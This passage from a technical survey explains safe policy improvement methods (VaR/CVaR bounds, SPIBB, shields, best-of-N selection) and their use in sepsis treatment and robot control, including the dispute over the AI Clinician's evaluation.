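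The method then sorts the losses and estimates the VaR from them, with an allowance for the limited number of samples. With 1,000 samples, the 961st smallest loss is a 95% upper confidence bound on the VaR, the loss that only 5% of plausible reward functions exceed. The calculation treats the samples as independent, although the sampling procedure produces correlated ones.

This loss is measured against the optimal policy instead of a baseline. No baseline can beat the optimal policy, so a policy with a small loss is at most slightly worse than any baseline under the same reward function. However, a policy may have a large loss and still be better than the one in use.

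On 200 random grids, the bound was at least as high as the true loss 98% of the time. It exceeded the true loss by an average of 0.94 after one demonstration and 0.13 after nine. An older theoretical bound would need 23,146 demonstrations to come as close as the new bound does after a single demonstration.

Brown and Niekum also ranked three driving policies using a single demonstration of safe driving. They compared their bound with one that assumes the worst possible reward function.

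| Driving policy | Collisions | VaR bound on loss | Worst-case bound on loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids other cars, prefers the right lane | 0 | 0.85 | 5.51 |
| Stays on the road, ignores other cars | 13.65 | 1.09 | 1.93 |
| Stays on the road, tries to hit other cars | 42.75 | 2.44 | 4.11 |

The worst-case bound ranks the safe driver last because it penalizes the largest difference from the demonstration, and the safe driver differs mainly in its choice of lane. The VaR bound ranks all three correctly because it gives weight to reward functions under which the demonstrator's actions make sense.

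The VaR bound depends on how reliable the method assumes the demonstrator is. When one in five of the demonstrator's actions was random but the method assumed a nearly perfect demonstrator, the bound often underestimated the loss. VaR also doesn't measure how large losses are beyond its threshold, and finding the policy with the best VaR is NP-hard.

Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, use CVaR instead, and can compare a policy directly with the demonstrator's. If $\Delta(\pi,R)$ is the policy's expected return minus the demonstrator's under reward function $R$, they maximize

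$$\lambda\, E_R[\Delta(\pi,R)] + (1-\lambda)\, \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[\Delta(\pi,R)]$$

Here $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1, and both terms range over the plausible reward functions. When the transitions are known and there are finitely many states and actions, this is a linear program.

Suppose the operator of the two roads thinks there is a 90% chance that −40 is the right value for an accident and a 10% chance that it should be −200. The new road gains 1.4 over the baseline in the first case and loses 6.6 in the second. Its average gain is 0.6, but its CVaR at 0.1 is −6.6. The objective is higher for the new road only if $\lambda$ is above about 0.92.

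Brown and colleagues tested the algorithm on a grid with one demonstration that stayed on white cells, which left the penalty for red cells unclear. With $\lambda = 0$ and a focus on the worst 5% of reward functions, the policy that maximized CVaR relative to the demonstrator avoided red cells entirely. The policy that maximized the CVaR of its own return took a shortcut through one red cell, because white cells might also carry a penalty. That possibility matters less when the policy is compared with the demonstrator, because a penalty on white cells would lower the demonstrator's return too.

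*Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) extends the method to continuous states and actions and to unknown transitions. Its algorithm scores each episode under every sampled reward function, so the extra caution requires more computation but no more episodes.

Both methods average over episodes before they apply CVaR, so if the operator were certain that an accident is worth −40, either method would choose the new road at any $\lambda$. Brown and colleagues say that their method does not guarantee safety. It can protect only against reward functions in its sample, so if they all understate the harm of an accident, the CVaR will too.

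## Algorithms that guarantee improvement over the baseline

Once an operator has settled what "no worse than the baseline" means, an algorithm has to find such a policy using only a log. If $\rho(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ in the true MDP and $\pi_b$ is the baseline, the usual aim of *safe policy improvement* is

$$P\big(\rho(\pi) \ge \rho(\pi_b) - \zeta\big) \ge 1-\delta$$

where $\zeta$ is the margin and the probability is over the datasets that the baseline could have produced. One approach tests a finished policy before release. Others restrict the learning itself, by copying the baseline where data are scarce or by keeping every change small.

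### Propose and test

*High Confidence Policy Improvement*, the 2015 paper by Thomas and colleagues, splits the logged data in two. Any learning algorithm can use the first part to propose a candidate policy. The second part is used to calculate a lower confidence bound on the candidate's expected return, using importance weights. The operator deploys the candidate only if this bound exceeds the baseline's return, and otherwise keeps the baseline.

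Splitting the data is necessary because a candidate policy's estimated performance is usually too high on the data used to train it. On separate data, a valid 95% bound fails at most 5% of the time, however poor the learning algorithm was. This guarantee covers only one test, so an operator who tries several candidates on the same data needs a stricter bound for each.

*Policy Learning with Abstention* applies the same idea to problems with a single yes-or-no decision, such as whether to treat a patient. The learned policy can answer yes or no, or abstain. When it abstains, the baseline decides. The method then uses held-out data to compute a lower bound on the gain over the baseline. In more than 2,000 repetitions on synthetic data, it returned a policy worse than the baseline at most 5% of the time, as intended.

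Abstaining can make the test much easier to pass. Suppose a change helps in 10% of cases and makes no difference on average in the rest. A policy that makes the change only in that 10% has the same average gain as one that makes it everywhere. But it needs about a tenth as much data to pass, because in the other 90% its difference from the baseline is exactly zero and adds no noise.

### Copying the baseline where data are scarce

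Testing can screen out bad policies, but it doesn't help produce good ones. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) adds caution to the learning step. Its algorithm, SPIBB, counts how often each *state-action pair* (one action in one state) occurs in the log. If a pair occurs too rarely, the new policy copies the baseline's probability for it. "Bootstrapping" here means falling back on the baseline, not resampling a log.

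Let $n(s,a)$ be the number of times action $a$ occurs in state $s$, and let $m$ be the threshold. SPIBB estimates an MDP from the log, calculates the current policy's value $\hat Q(s,a)$ for each pair in that MDP, and updates the policy:

$$\pi'(a|s) = \begin{cases} \pi_b(a|s) & \text{if } n(s,a) < m \\ \sum_{a':\, n(s,a') \ge m} \pi_b(a'|s) & \text{if } a \text{ has the highest } \hat Q \text{ among actions with } n \ge m \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

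It then evaluates the new policy and repeats the update until nothing changes.

Laroche and colleagues work through an example with one state and four actions. The last column shows a variant that can lower the probability of a rare action but never raise it.

| Action | Samples | Estimated value | Baseline | SPIBB | Variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Too few | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | Enough | 2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
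| 3 | Enough | 3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 4 | Too few | 4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

SPIBB first copies the baseline's probabilities of 0.1 for action 1 and 0.2 for action 4. The baseline gave the other two actions a total probability of 0.7, and SPIBB assigns all of it to action 3, which has the higher estimated value of the two. This raises the average estimated value in this state from 2.6 to 3.0. An unrestricted learner would always take action 4, whose high estimate comes from very little data.

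Laroche and colleagues tested SPIBB on a 5-by-5 grid, where the baseline had an expected return of 0.4 and the best policy 0.6. They generated 100,000 logs of each size and trained a policy on each log. Learning without restrictions improved on the baseline on average but fairly often produced catastrophic policies, even from some very large logs. The baseline took some actions so rarely that a large log contained only one or two examples of them, and unrestricted learning relied on those examples. For the worst 1% of logs, SPIBB still matched or beat the baseline, with slight exceptions for low thresholds and logs of ten episodes.

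High Confidence Policy Improvement was nearly safe in the same test, but its policies were further from optimal. It performed best with a permitted error rate of 90%, which leaves little of the intended guarantee. A robust MDP, which maximizes the worst-case return, performed worst. Its policies kept the agent in the middle of the grid, where the log had the most data, instead of moving it toward the goal.

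SPIBB is less useful when the baseline is bad. On random MDPs with a poor baseline, unrestricted learning performed better on average and was safer, and SPIBB was too conservative when there was little logged data. With a very good baseline, only the SPIBB methods were safe in the worst 1% of runs.

For larger problems, Laroche and colleagues replaced the counts with a measure of how many similar states the log contains, and used a neural network to learn the values. In a simulated helicopter task, the network alone performed significantly worse than the baseline on average. With a threshold of at least 8, the restricted version, which the proof does not cover, improved on the baseline in both the mean and the average of the worst tenth of runs.

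SPIBB also requires the baseline's action probabilities, which are unknown when the baseline is a human driver or doctor. In *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019) estimate these probabilities from the logged data and prove that a guarantee relative to the true baseline still holds. In their experiments, using the estimate instead of the true probabilities reduced performance only slightly.

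### How much data the guarantee requires

Laroche and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, SPIBB's policy falls short of the baseline by at most

$$\zeta = \frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{m}\log\frac{2|S||A|2^{|S|}}{\delta}} \;-\; \hat\rho(\pi) + \hat\rho(\pi_b)$$

where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible absolute value, and $\hat\rho$ is the expected return in the estimated MDP. The theorem in the main text prints the logarithm outside the square root, but the version with the proof has it inside, as here. The last two terms give credit for the estimated gain. An operator cannot know that gain before training, so to choose $m$ in advance one leaves it out and solves for the threshold:

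$$m = \frac{32V_{\max}^2}{\zeta^2(1-\gamma)^2}\log\frac{2|S||A|2^{|S|}}{\delta}$$

With 50 states, 4 actions, a discount factor of 0.95, a margin of 10% of $V_{\max}$ and 95% confidence, the fraction is 32/(0.01 × 0.0025), or 1.28 million, and the logarithm is 43.6. The threshold is therefore about 56 million samples for each state-action pair where the policy is to change. At a discount factor of 0.99, it would be 25 times as high.

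Galesloot and colleagues used thresholds of 3 to 7 in their 2026 experiments. For the 50-state problem, the formula gives a margin of about 430 times $V_{\max}$ at a threshold of 3 and about 280 times at 7. Two policies cannot differ by more than $2V_{\max}$, so the theorem is true at these thresholds but doesn't rule out any possible difference. The margin only drops below $2V_{\max}$ at about 140,000 samples per pair.

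SPIBB is still a sensible rule and has performed well in simulations. It copies the baseline for actions that rarely appear in the log, which prevents the errors that ruin unrestricted learning. But a threshold of 3 or 4 does not protect against rare accidents. Suppose the true accident probability on the new road is 10%, which makes its expected return 6.8, compared with 8 for the old road. If a log contains four trips on the new road, there is a 66% chance that none of them ended in an accident. If none did, the estimated return is 12, and SPIBB with a threshold of 4 sends every vehicle down the new road.

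### Reducing the data requirement

Much of the number comes from the factor $2^{|S|}$, which allows for an action that could lead to any state in the MDP. Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023), in *More for Less*, avoid it by treating each transition as a series of yes-or-no questions. If an action can lead to four states, the first question is whether the next state is state 1. If it isn't, the next question is whether it is state 2, and so on. The agent never has to ask these questions, because they appear only in the proof. Each one has two possible answers, and the logarithm becomes

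$$\log\frac{8|S|^2|A|^2}{\delta}$$

In the 50-state example, this reduces the threshold from 56 million to about 20 million. A second bound, based on the exact distribution of a probability estimated from yes-or-no outcomes, reduces it further to about 15 million. The reduction grows with the number of states, because the old threshold grows roughly in proportion to that number and the new ones grow only with its logarithm.

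Wienhöft and colleagues acknowledge that such counts are still infeasible. In their experiments, they therefore chose a small threshold for ordinary SPIBB, calculated the margin it implied, and ran SPIBB again with the lower thresholds that their bounds allowed for the same margin. On a 25-state grid, the policy learned with the lower thresholds began to improve on the baseline with about half as much data as ordinary SPIBB needed.

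*Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (Engelen, Pérez and Suilen, 2025) uses knowledge about the system to reduce the data needed. If the probability of slipping is the same on every square of an icy grid, for example, the method pools the samples from all the squares. It can also remove some actions without using any data, because no optimal policy uses an action whose best possible result is worse than the result that another action guarantees.

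Each technique reduced the data needed by up to two orders of magnitude in some environments and had no effect in others. A more exact way of removing actions was impractical, because one solver took six hours to check a single state-action pair and another had not finished after twelve.

Pooling has a drawback for safety because a wrong estimate affects every square at once. In three environments, the worst runs fell further below the baseline than with ordinary SPIBB. Engelen and colleagues point out that all these losses were within the margin, but the margin was wide. In a 20-round game of rock-paper-scissors, it was 41.4 at a threshold of 200. If each round is worth at most 1 point either way, two policies cannot differ by more than 40, so that margin would allow any possible loss. Raising the threshold to 1,000 reduced the margin to 19.1 and also reduced the losses.

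### Keeping the new policy close to the baseline

For each state-action pair, SPIBB either copies the baseline's probability or ignores it. A less strict constraint lets the policy change everywhere, but by less where the data are poor. The *performance difference lemma*, an exact formula for the difference in expected return between two policies, justifies this constraint.

Let $Q_b(s,a)$ be the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the baseline afterwards. Imagine an agent that follows the new policy $\pi$ for the first $k$ steps and the baseline from then on, and call its expected return $W_k$. Then $W_0$ is the baseline's expected return, and $W_k$ approaches that of the new policy as $k$ grows. The agents behind $W_k$ and $W_{k+1}$ behave differently only at one step, when the state is $S_k$, so

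$$W_{k+1} - W_k = \gamma^k E_\pi\Big[\sum_a \big(\pi(a|S_k) - \pi_b(a|S_k)\big)\, Q_b(S_k,a)\Big]$$

Adding these differences over all $k$ makes the intermediate terms cancel and leaves

$$\rho(\pi) - \rho(\pi_b) = \sum_s d_\pi(s) \sum_a \big(\pi(a|s) - \pi_b(a|s)\big)\, Q_b(s,a)$$

Here $d_\pi(s)$ is the expected number of visits to state $s$ under the new policy, with later visits discounted, and its sum over all states is $1/(1-\gamma)$. In the two-road example there is one state and one visit. A policy that takes the new road on a fifth of trips therefore gains 0.2 × 9.4 − 0.2 × 8 = 0.28, the same as the direct calculation.

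The lemma is useful because $Q_b$ is a property of the baseline, and the baseline produced the log. To estimate it for a given pair, one can average the logged returns that followed that pair. If no return exceeds $G_{\max}$ in absolute value and the averaged returns are independent, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ every estimate $\hat Q_b(s,a)$ is within $e(s,a)\,G_{\max}$ of the truth, where

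$$e(s,a) = \sqrt{\frac{2}{n(s,a)}\log\frac{2|S||A|}{\delta}}$$

Now impose two conditions in every state:

$$\sum_a e(s,a)\,\big|\pi(a|s) - \pi_b(a|s)\big| \le \varepsilon, \qquad \sum_a \big(\pi(a|s) - \pi_b(a|s)\big)\,\hat Q_b(s,a) \ge 0$$

The condition on the left limits the total change, and counts changes to poorly known actions more heavily. The condition on the right requires the new policy to look at least as good as the baseline according to the estimates. The true inner sum in the lemma can then be no lower than $-\varepsilon G_{\max}$, because it equals the estimated sum plus the effect of the errors. Multiplying by the total number of visits gives

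$$\rho(\pi) \ge \rho(\pi_b) - \frac{\varepsilon\, G_{\max}}{1-\gamma}$$

For the example with 50 states, a margin of 10% of $G_{\max}$ requires $\varepsilon = 0.005$. If the log contains 10,000 samples of each of two actions, the policy may move about 6% of its probability from one to the other. Moving all of it requires about 2.9 million samples of each action, far fewer than SPIBB's 56 million, because the method estimates one average per state-action pair instead of a full set of transition probabilities.

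### An error in an earlier proof

Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019) introduced the limit on weighted changes in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* and described their algorithms as provably safe. The algorithms did not require the policy to look at least as good as the baseline in every state. The proof instead assumed that, in the data, the uncertainty at the next state-action pair is on average less than $1/\gamma$ times the uncertainty at the current one.

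Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022) showed in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* that this assumption fails in very simple problems. If a state leads to $k$ other states with equal probability, each of them gets about $1/k$ of its visits. Uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of visits, so it is about $\sqrt{k}$ times as high in those next states. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the assumption allows uncertainty to grow by a factor of up to 1.05, but two next states already give a factor of 1.41. In their tests on random MDPs, the assumption never held for every state-action pair when the discount factor was above 0.6.

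The bound derived above is their correction, which adds the missing condition. They tested it on a simulated boat that earns more reward the closer it stays to a waterfall but has to start again if it goes over. The problem has only 25 states and 5 actions. The baseline's expected return was 29.5, and they chose $\varepsilon$ to guarantee at least 21.5. The table gives the average return in the worst 1% of 10,000 runs, with the guaranteed return in parentheses.

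| Method | 5,000 steps in the log | 100,000 steps | 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected method | 29.6 (21.5) | 30.4 (21.5) | 32.1 (21.5) |
| Same, using the variance of returns | 29.6 (21.5) | 30.9 (21.5) | 35.4 (21.5) |
| DUIPI | 29.7 (25.2) | 30.1 (29.5) | 38.0 (37.6) |

The guarantee held in every run, but substantial improvement took hundreds of thousands of steps. DUIPI, an older method that penalizes actions with uncertain values, did best with large logs. Its guarantee is only approximate because it assumes normally distributed values and ignores correlations between them. The corrected method's guarantee is also weakened here because its proof requires independent returns, and these returns came from overlapping stretches of one long trajectory.

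Scholl and colleagues left SPIBB out of this test because it would need too much data. They give its threshold as 1,832,114 samples per state-action pair for 95% confidence, but that figure corresponds to 5% confidence. The correct threshold for 95% is about 2.07 million.

When each method was tuned for performance without regard to its guarantees, methods that penalize uncertain actions usually had the best average performance. Methods that restrict the policy did better in the worst 1% of runs, at least with small logs. The best restricting method, which limits only how much the policy can raise the probability of uncertain actions, has no safety proof. Neither does the SPIBB variant that can drop rare actions, which usually beat the original. An operator may therefore have to choose between a method with a proof and one that works better in tests.

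### Improving through a learned model

All these proofs assume a table of states. In *Deep SPI*, Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025) extend the idea to neural networks that learn a *world model*, a compressed representation of the environment that predicts the next state and reward. They prove that each update improves the policy if the new policy stays within a certain neighborhood of the current one. They also link the model's prediction errors to the quality of its representation. On 57 Atari games, their algorithm matched or exceeded strong standard methods, including PPO.

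Their method learns online, so the baseline at each update is the previous policy, and the agent has to run each new policy to collect more data. This suits a simulator, but an operator who must approve a single policy from a fixed log cannot use the guarantee in this form.

### When the baseline is unsafe

All these guarantees are relative to the baseline. SPIBB copies the baseline where data are scarcest, so if the baseline takes dangerous actions in rarely visited states, the new policy takes them too. Galesloot and colleagues address this with a *shield*, which removes actions that are too likely to lead to an unsafe state. The operator has to specify the unsafe states, the target states and which transitions are possible, and the method estimates the transition probabilities from the log.

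Their method first builds an *interval MDP*, in which each transition has a range of probabilities instead of a single value. The range extends on either side of the estimate by

$$\eta = \sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta_T)}{2\,n(s,a)}}$$

where $\delta_T$ is the total permitted error, 10% in their experiments, divided by the number of possible transitions. With probability at least 90%, every true probability then lies within its range. In an MDP with 50 states, 4 actions and 4 possible next states for each action, $\eta$ is about 0.70 after 10 samples and 0.07 after 1,000. An accident that never occurred in the log still has a positive upper limit, because the operator has listed it as possible.

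The next step calculates, for each state, the highest probability of reaching a target without entering an unsafe state, assuming the worst transition probabilities within the ranges. It sets $V$ to 1 in target states and 0 in unsafe ones, and solves for the rest:

$$V(s) = \max_a Q(s,a), \qquad Q(s,a) = \min_{P \text{ in range}} \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\,V(s')$$

The shield allows an action only if $Q(s,a)$ exceeds $1-\theta$, where $\theta$ is the tolerated probability of failure.

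Suppose each of the two roads has two possible outcomes and the log's estimate of the accident probability on the new road is 5%. With $\theta = 0.2$, the shield blocks the new road until the log contains about 98 trips on it. With $\theta = 0.06$, the shield blocks it until the log contains about 22,000. If $\theta$ is below the true probability of 5%, the shield will almost certainly block the road no matter how large the log is. The other methods in this section would switch to the new road once they had enough data, because its expected return is higher.

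After building the shield, the method applies it to the baseline and divides the probability of blocked actions equally among the allowed ones. It then runs SPIBB, keeping the probability of blocked actions at zero. The improvement guarantee is thus relative to the shielded baseline, which may have a lower expected return than the original.

The shield guarantees only that each allowed action can be followed by some policy that keeps the probability of failure at or below $\theta$. The agent may not follow that policy, and the shield does not account for risks already taken. Suppose an agent can finish safely at any time or take a shortcut that has a 15% chance of a crash and otherwise leaves it free to choose again. With $\theta = 0.2$, the shield allows the shortcut every time. A policy that keeps choosing the shortcut has about an 80% chance of crashing within ten attempts.

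The theorem also assumes that every state has at least one allowed action. If no action meets the threshold, the method allows the least risky one and any others with similar risk. This probably happens often with small logs because the ranges are so wide, and the shield then mainly ranks actions by risk.

Galesloot and colleagues tested the shield on SPIBB and DUIPI in four simulated environments, with 1,000 runs for each setting, so the worst 1% is an average of ten runs. With small logs, the shielded versions generally did better both on average and in their worst runs. The difference was largest in a simplified Pac-Man maze with about 118,000 states, where the worst 1% of shielded runs beat the average unshielded run at every log size. On a frozen lake with holes, shielded policies learned from small logs avoided the holes but never reached the goal. With large logs, the shielded and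 unshielded versions performed similarly.

In three of the four environments the baseline acted at random half the time, so the shield had many dangerous actions to remove. A shield would probably add less to a careful baseline. A fixed $\theta$ can also become less protective as data accumulate, because the ranges narrow and the shield allows more actions. In some environments this made the shielded baseline worse.

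### A no-harm rule for language-model samples

The fallback to a baseline also works for a language model that an operator cannot retrain. In *best-of-N sampling*, the model writes $N$ responses to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the user sees the highest-scoring one. The baseline is $N = 1$. With a larger $N$, the selected response scores higher, but it may be one that the reward model overrates. *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows this on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where the score kept rising with $N$ while accuracy peaked and then fell.

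They choose $N$ from a log that contains one response per prompt and its true reward, such as whether the answer was correct. Importance sampling normally requires the probability of each response, which many commercial models do not reveal. Here the ratio depends only on the response's rank. If a response scores higher than a fraction $F$ of the model's other responses, best-of-N sampling returns it about

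$$N F^{N-1}$$

times as often as a single sample would. Any of the $N$ draws could be this response, and the other $N-1$ must all score lower. For $N = 8$, a response at the 90th percentile has a weight of 3.8 and one at the median has a weight of 0.06. For $N = 256$, the weight is about 20 at the 99th percentile and approaches 256 at the top. The operator can estimate $F$ by drawing extra samples from the model and scoring them.

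A doubly robust estimator combines these weights with predicted rewards to estimate the gain over $N = 1$ for each candidate value of $N$. The rule then computes a lower confidence bound on each gain and selects the $N$ with the highest bound, or keeps $N = 1$ if no bound is positive. The bounds hold simultaneously, so they account for the choice among several values of $N$.

Schweisthal and colleagues prove that the chance of choosing an $N$ worse than the baseline is at most the chosen error rate plus a term that vanishes as the log grows. This is a weaker kind of guarantee than SPIBB's because it doesn't give a required log size, but their method can recommend a change without millions of samples. The approximation was good in a simulation with $N = 256$, where their 95% intervals for single values contained the true value 94% of the time.

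In another test, on GSM8K with a strong language model and a reward model that often misjudged its answers, always using $N = 256$ frequently reduced accuracy. Choosing the $N$ with the highest estimated accuracy did so less often, and the no-harm rule did so least often. The rule defines harm as a drop in average accuracy over all prompts, so it can approve an $N$ that worsens the answers to some prompts if it improves the answers to enough others.

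## Use in medicine, vehicles and aircraft

Researchers have tested safe policy improvement mostly on grids and games, where, unlike in a hospital or an airline, they know the true MDP and can measure how a new policy really performs. Three applications show how the theory works in settings closer to practice: drug doses for patients with sepsis, a mobile robot among obstacles, and an aircraft close to a stall.

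### Sepsis treatment

Sepsis is an infection that leads to life-threatening organ failure. Doctors treat it partly with intravenous fluids and *vasopressors*, drugs that raise blood pressure, but nobody knows the best doses and practice varies widely. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) describes the AI Clinician, a policy that recommends both doses. It learned from the records of 17,083 intensive care admissions in Boston, using this MDP:

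- State: one of 750 groups of similar patients, based on 48 variables such as vital signs and laboratory results. The state changes every 4 hours, for up to 72 hours.
- Actions: five dose levels for each treatment, or 25 combinations.
- Reward: 100 at the end of the record if the patient was alive 90 days after admission, and −100 if not. The discount factor is 0.99.
- Baseline: the doctors' own decisions, whose probabilities have to be estimated from the records.

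Komorowski and colleagues counted transitions in 80% of the records, excluded those that occurred fewer than five times, and solved the resulting MDP for the highest expected return. Those records contained roughly 200,000 steps, about 14 per patient, or an average of about ten for each of the 18,750 state-action pairs.

They used no risk measure for chance variation, but one would have made little difference with this reward. Ignoring discounting, if a fraction $p$ of patients die, CVaR is $100 - 200p/\alpha$ when $p$ is below $\alpha$ and −100 otherwise. The policy with the fewest deaths therefore has the best CVaR as well as the best mean. At $\alpha = 0.1$, CVaR is the same for all policies with mortality above 10%, and 90-day mortality in these records was 18.9%.

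"The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care" used confidence bounds to allow for limited data. The researchers trained 500 versions of the policy, each on 80% of the records, and estimated each one's value on the other 20%, using importance sampling with normalized weights and bootstrapping. They kept the version with the highest 95% lower bound, which was above the 95% upper bound for the doctors. Choosing the best of 500 versions on the same data makes its lower bound too optimistic, but they then tested the chosen policy on separate records of 79,073 admissions to 128 other intensive care units. There, the median estimated value was 84.5 for the AI Clinician and 56.9 for the doctors. The AI Clinician recommended less fluid on average than the doctors gave, and it recommended vasopressors 30% of the time, compared with 17% for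 the doctors.

The estimated gain is suspiciously large. With returns of 100 for survival and −100 for death, an average of 84.5 requires a mortality below 8%, and discounting makes the required figure even lower. Hospital mortality in the test records was 16.4%. If the estimate were right, the policy would have more than halved deaths by adjusting two treatments, although, according to the paper, 10 to 15 years of attempts to reduce sepsis mortality with new treatments had all failed.

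### The dispute over the evaluation

The AI Clinician recommends a single action in each state, so any episode in which the doctor did something else would get a weight of zero. For the evaluation, Komorowski and colleagues assumed that the policy takes the recommended action 99% of the time and divides the remaining 1% among the other 24 actions. Even if doctors take the recommended action and another action equally often, a step with the other action gets a ratio about 2,400 times smaller.

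Few episodes can match the recommended actions at every step. Doctors gave close to the recommended fluid dose about 36% of the time. If they also matched the full action 36% of the time, independently at each step, fewer than one in a million 14-step episodes would match throughout. In practice, matches are not independent across steps, because a patient who needs no drugs for three days can match at every step. The estimate may therefore depend heavily on patients who were less ill to begin with.

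*Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, a critique by Jeter and colleagues, reported that a policy that never gives either drug usually scored higher than the doctors in its own version of the analysis. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied that importance sampling evaluates such a policy only on the healthiest patients. They argued that the AI Clinician does not benefit from this bias in the same way, because it gives more vasopressor than doctors do, and that if the bias were prominent, the policy would mostly recommend no treatment.

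The reply shows that the AI Clinician is not simply a no-treatment policy, but its estimated value may still have the same bias. The policy still recommends no vasopressor about 70% of the time. The doctors' lower score is not evidence either way, because evaluating them on their own records requires no reweighting.

The estimate also depended on how Komorowski and colleagues modeled the doctors' behavior. When they kept one learned policy and modeled that behavior in 500 ways, the policy's lower bound exceeded the doctors' upper bound in only 66.4% of them.

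Two other findings in the policy's favor are weaker than they look. Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched the recommendations, but doctors may depart from the usual dose because a patient is sicker than the recorded variables suggest. The reply reports that episodes simulated from the MDP had a mortality of 22.47%, compared with 22.5% in the data. That simulation used the doctors' policy, so it checks the model's average mortality under existing treatment well, but doesn't check its predictions for other doses.

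Komorowski and colleagues answered some criticisms well. Jeter and colleagues had used only 5,366 patients, all of whom received both drugs, so their results are weak evidence about whether the original study can be reproduced. The AI Clinician also avoids very unusual treatments. In 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of the recorded decisions matched its recommendation, but in the other 237, 5% or fewer did. In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues describe the system as "nowhere near ready" for directly recommending doses to patients.

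### From records to the bedside

Few learned policies in medicine have been tested prospectively. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) reviewed 50 healthcare studies from 2016 to 2026 that learned policies from past data. Three tested their policy in a prospective human trial, two used a simulator, and 45 relied on historical data alone.

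British researchers planned a passive evaluation of the AI Clinician on live hospital data, which the Health Research Authority lists as *AI Clinician XP1*. A second study, *AI Clinician XP2*, was to run the system in real time in intensive care, with an estimated 64 participants. As of June 2026, its registry entry gave its status as unknown and had not changed since February 2023. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* reports a separate experiment that used 24 patient scenarios to study how the system's suggestions affect doctors' prescriptions.

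The sepsis systems that hospitals do use mainly raise alerts and leave treatment to doctors. The review *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* describes mixed results. With one system, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they did not, although the two groups may have differed in other ways. Another widely used system detected only 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of its alerts were correct.

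A policy can also address a single decision, which is much easier to test in a trial than a choice among 25 possible actions every four hours. According to HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock*, a team led by Johns Hopkins University used medical records to learn when to add vasopressin, a drug that doctors typically give if blood pressure stays dangerously low after a first vasopressor.

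### Changing only the decisions with enough data

Sharma, Benac and colleagues (2024), in *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement*, change doctors' decisions only where the records contain many similar cases. Their method, DPRL, allows an action $a$ in state $s$ if

$$n(s,a) \ge N \quad \text{and} \quad \hat Q_b(s,a) \ge \hat V_b(s)$$

where $n(s,a)$ is the number of times the action occurs in that state. The estimates $\hat Q_b$ and $\hat V_b$ are average logged returns, the first after that action and the second after any action in the state. If no action qualifies, the policy defers to the doctor. States with at least one qualifying action are called *decision points*.

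This helps when a common action leads to many different rare states. Suppose a treatment usually works, but each patient recovers in a slightly different way. A method that penalizes rarely visited states would reject the treatment because there is little data on any one recovery. DPRL averages the outcomes of everyone who received the treatment, so it can recommend the treatment.

Sharma and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the new policy falls short of the doctors by at most

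$$\frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\log\frac{C(N)}{\delta}}$$

where $C(N)$ is the number of state-action pairs with at least $N$ samples. Deferring costs nothing, so rarely visited parts of the MDP do not appear in the bound. In the earlier 50-state example, with a discount factor of 0.95 and a margin of 10% of $V_{\max}$, the required threshold is about 240,000 samples if 20 pairs reach it. SPIBB needed 56 million.

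DPRL also does not need the baseline's action probabilities for training. Sharma and colleagues found that SPIBB became much less safe in a grid world when it had to estimate these probabilities. Simão and colleagues had found only a slight loss, so the effect seems to depend on the problem.

Sharma and colleagues then applied a version for continuous states to intensive care patients with low blood pressure. It was the only one of four methods whose estimated value exceeded that of the doctors' decisions. It deferred to the doctors more than 95% of the time, leaving few enough changes for them to review quickly. Deferral also makes importance sampling more reliable, because the importance ratio is 1 wherever the policy leaves the decision to the doctor.

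The theorem gives no useful guarantee for this test, which used $N = 50$. With a discount factor of 0.95, the bound for continuous states would allow a shortfall of about 3.5 times $V_{\max}$ even if the policy changed decisions in just one small region. Returns here lie between 0 and $V_{\max}$, so the shortfall cannot exceed $V_{\max}$ anyway.

### A robot among obstacles

In a *reach-avoid task*, a robot must reach a goal while avoiding certain areas. *Safety-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Control* (Enwerem, Puranic and colleagues, 2025) simulates a small wheeled robot among ten obstacles and ten restricted areas. The state consists of 72 sensor readings, including distances from a laser scanner, and the actions set the torque on each wheel. The robot earns reward for moving closer to the goal, and a separate cost records contact with obstacles and restricted areas.

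The baseline is a network that predicts 32 quantiles of the future result for each action, with no safety term. The risk-averse version adds a penalty when the CVaR of the violation cost exceeds a limit. CVaR here is the average of the highest 10% or 5% of costs, since higher costs are worse.

| Training | Goals reached in 100 episodes | Mean violation cost |
|---|---|---|
| No safety term | 239 | 0.05 |
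| Penalty on the mean cost | 329 | 0.06 |
| Penalty on CVaR | 448 | 0.05 |

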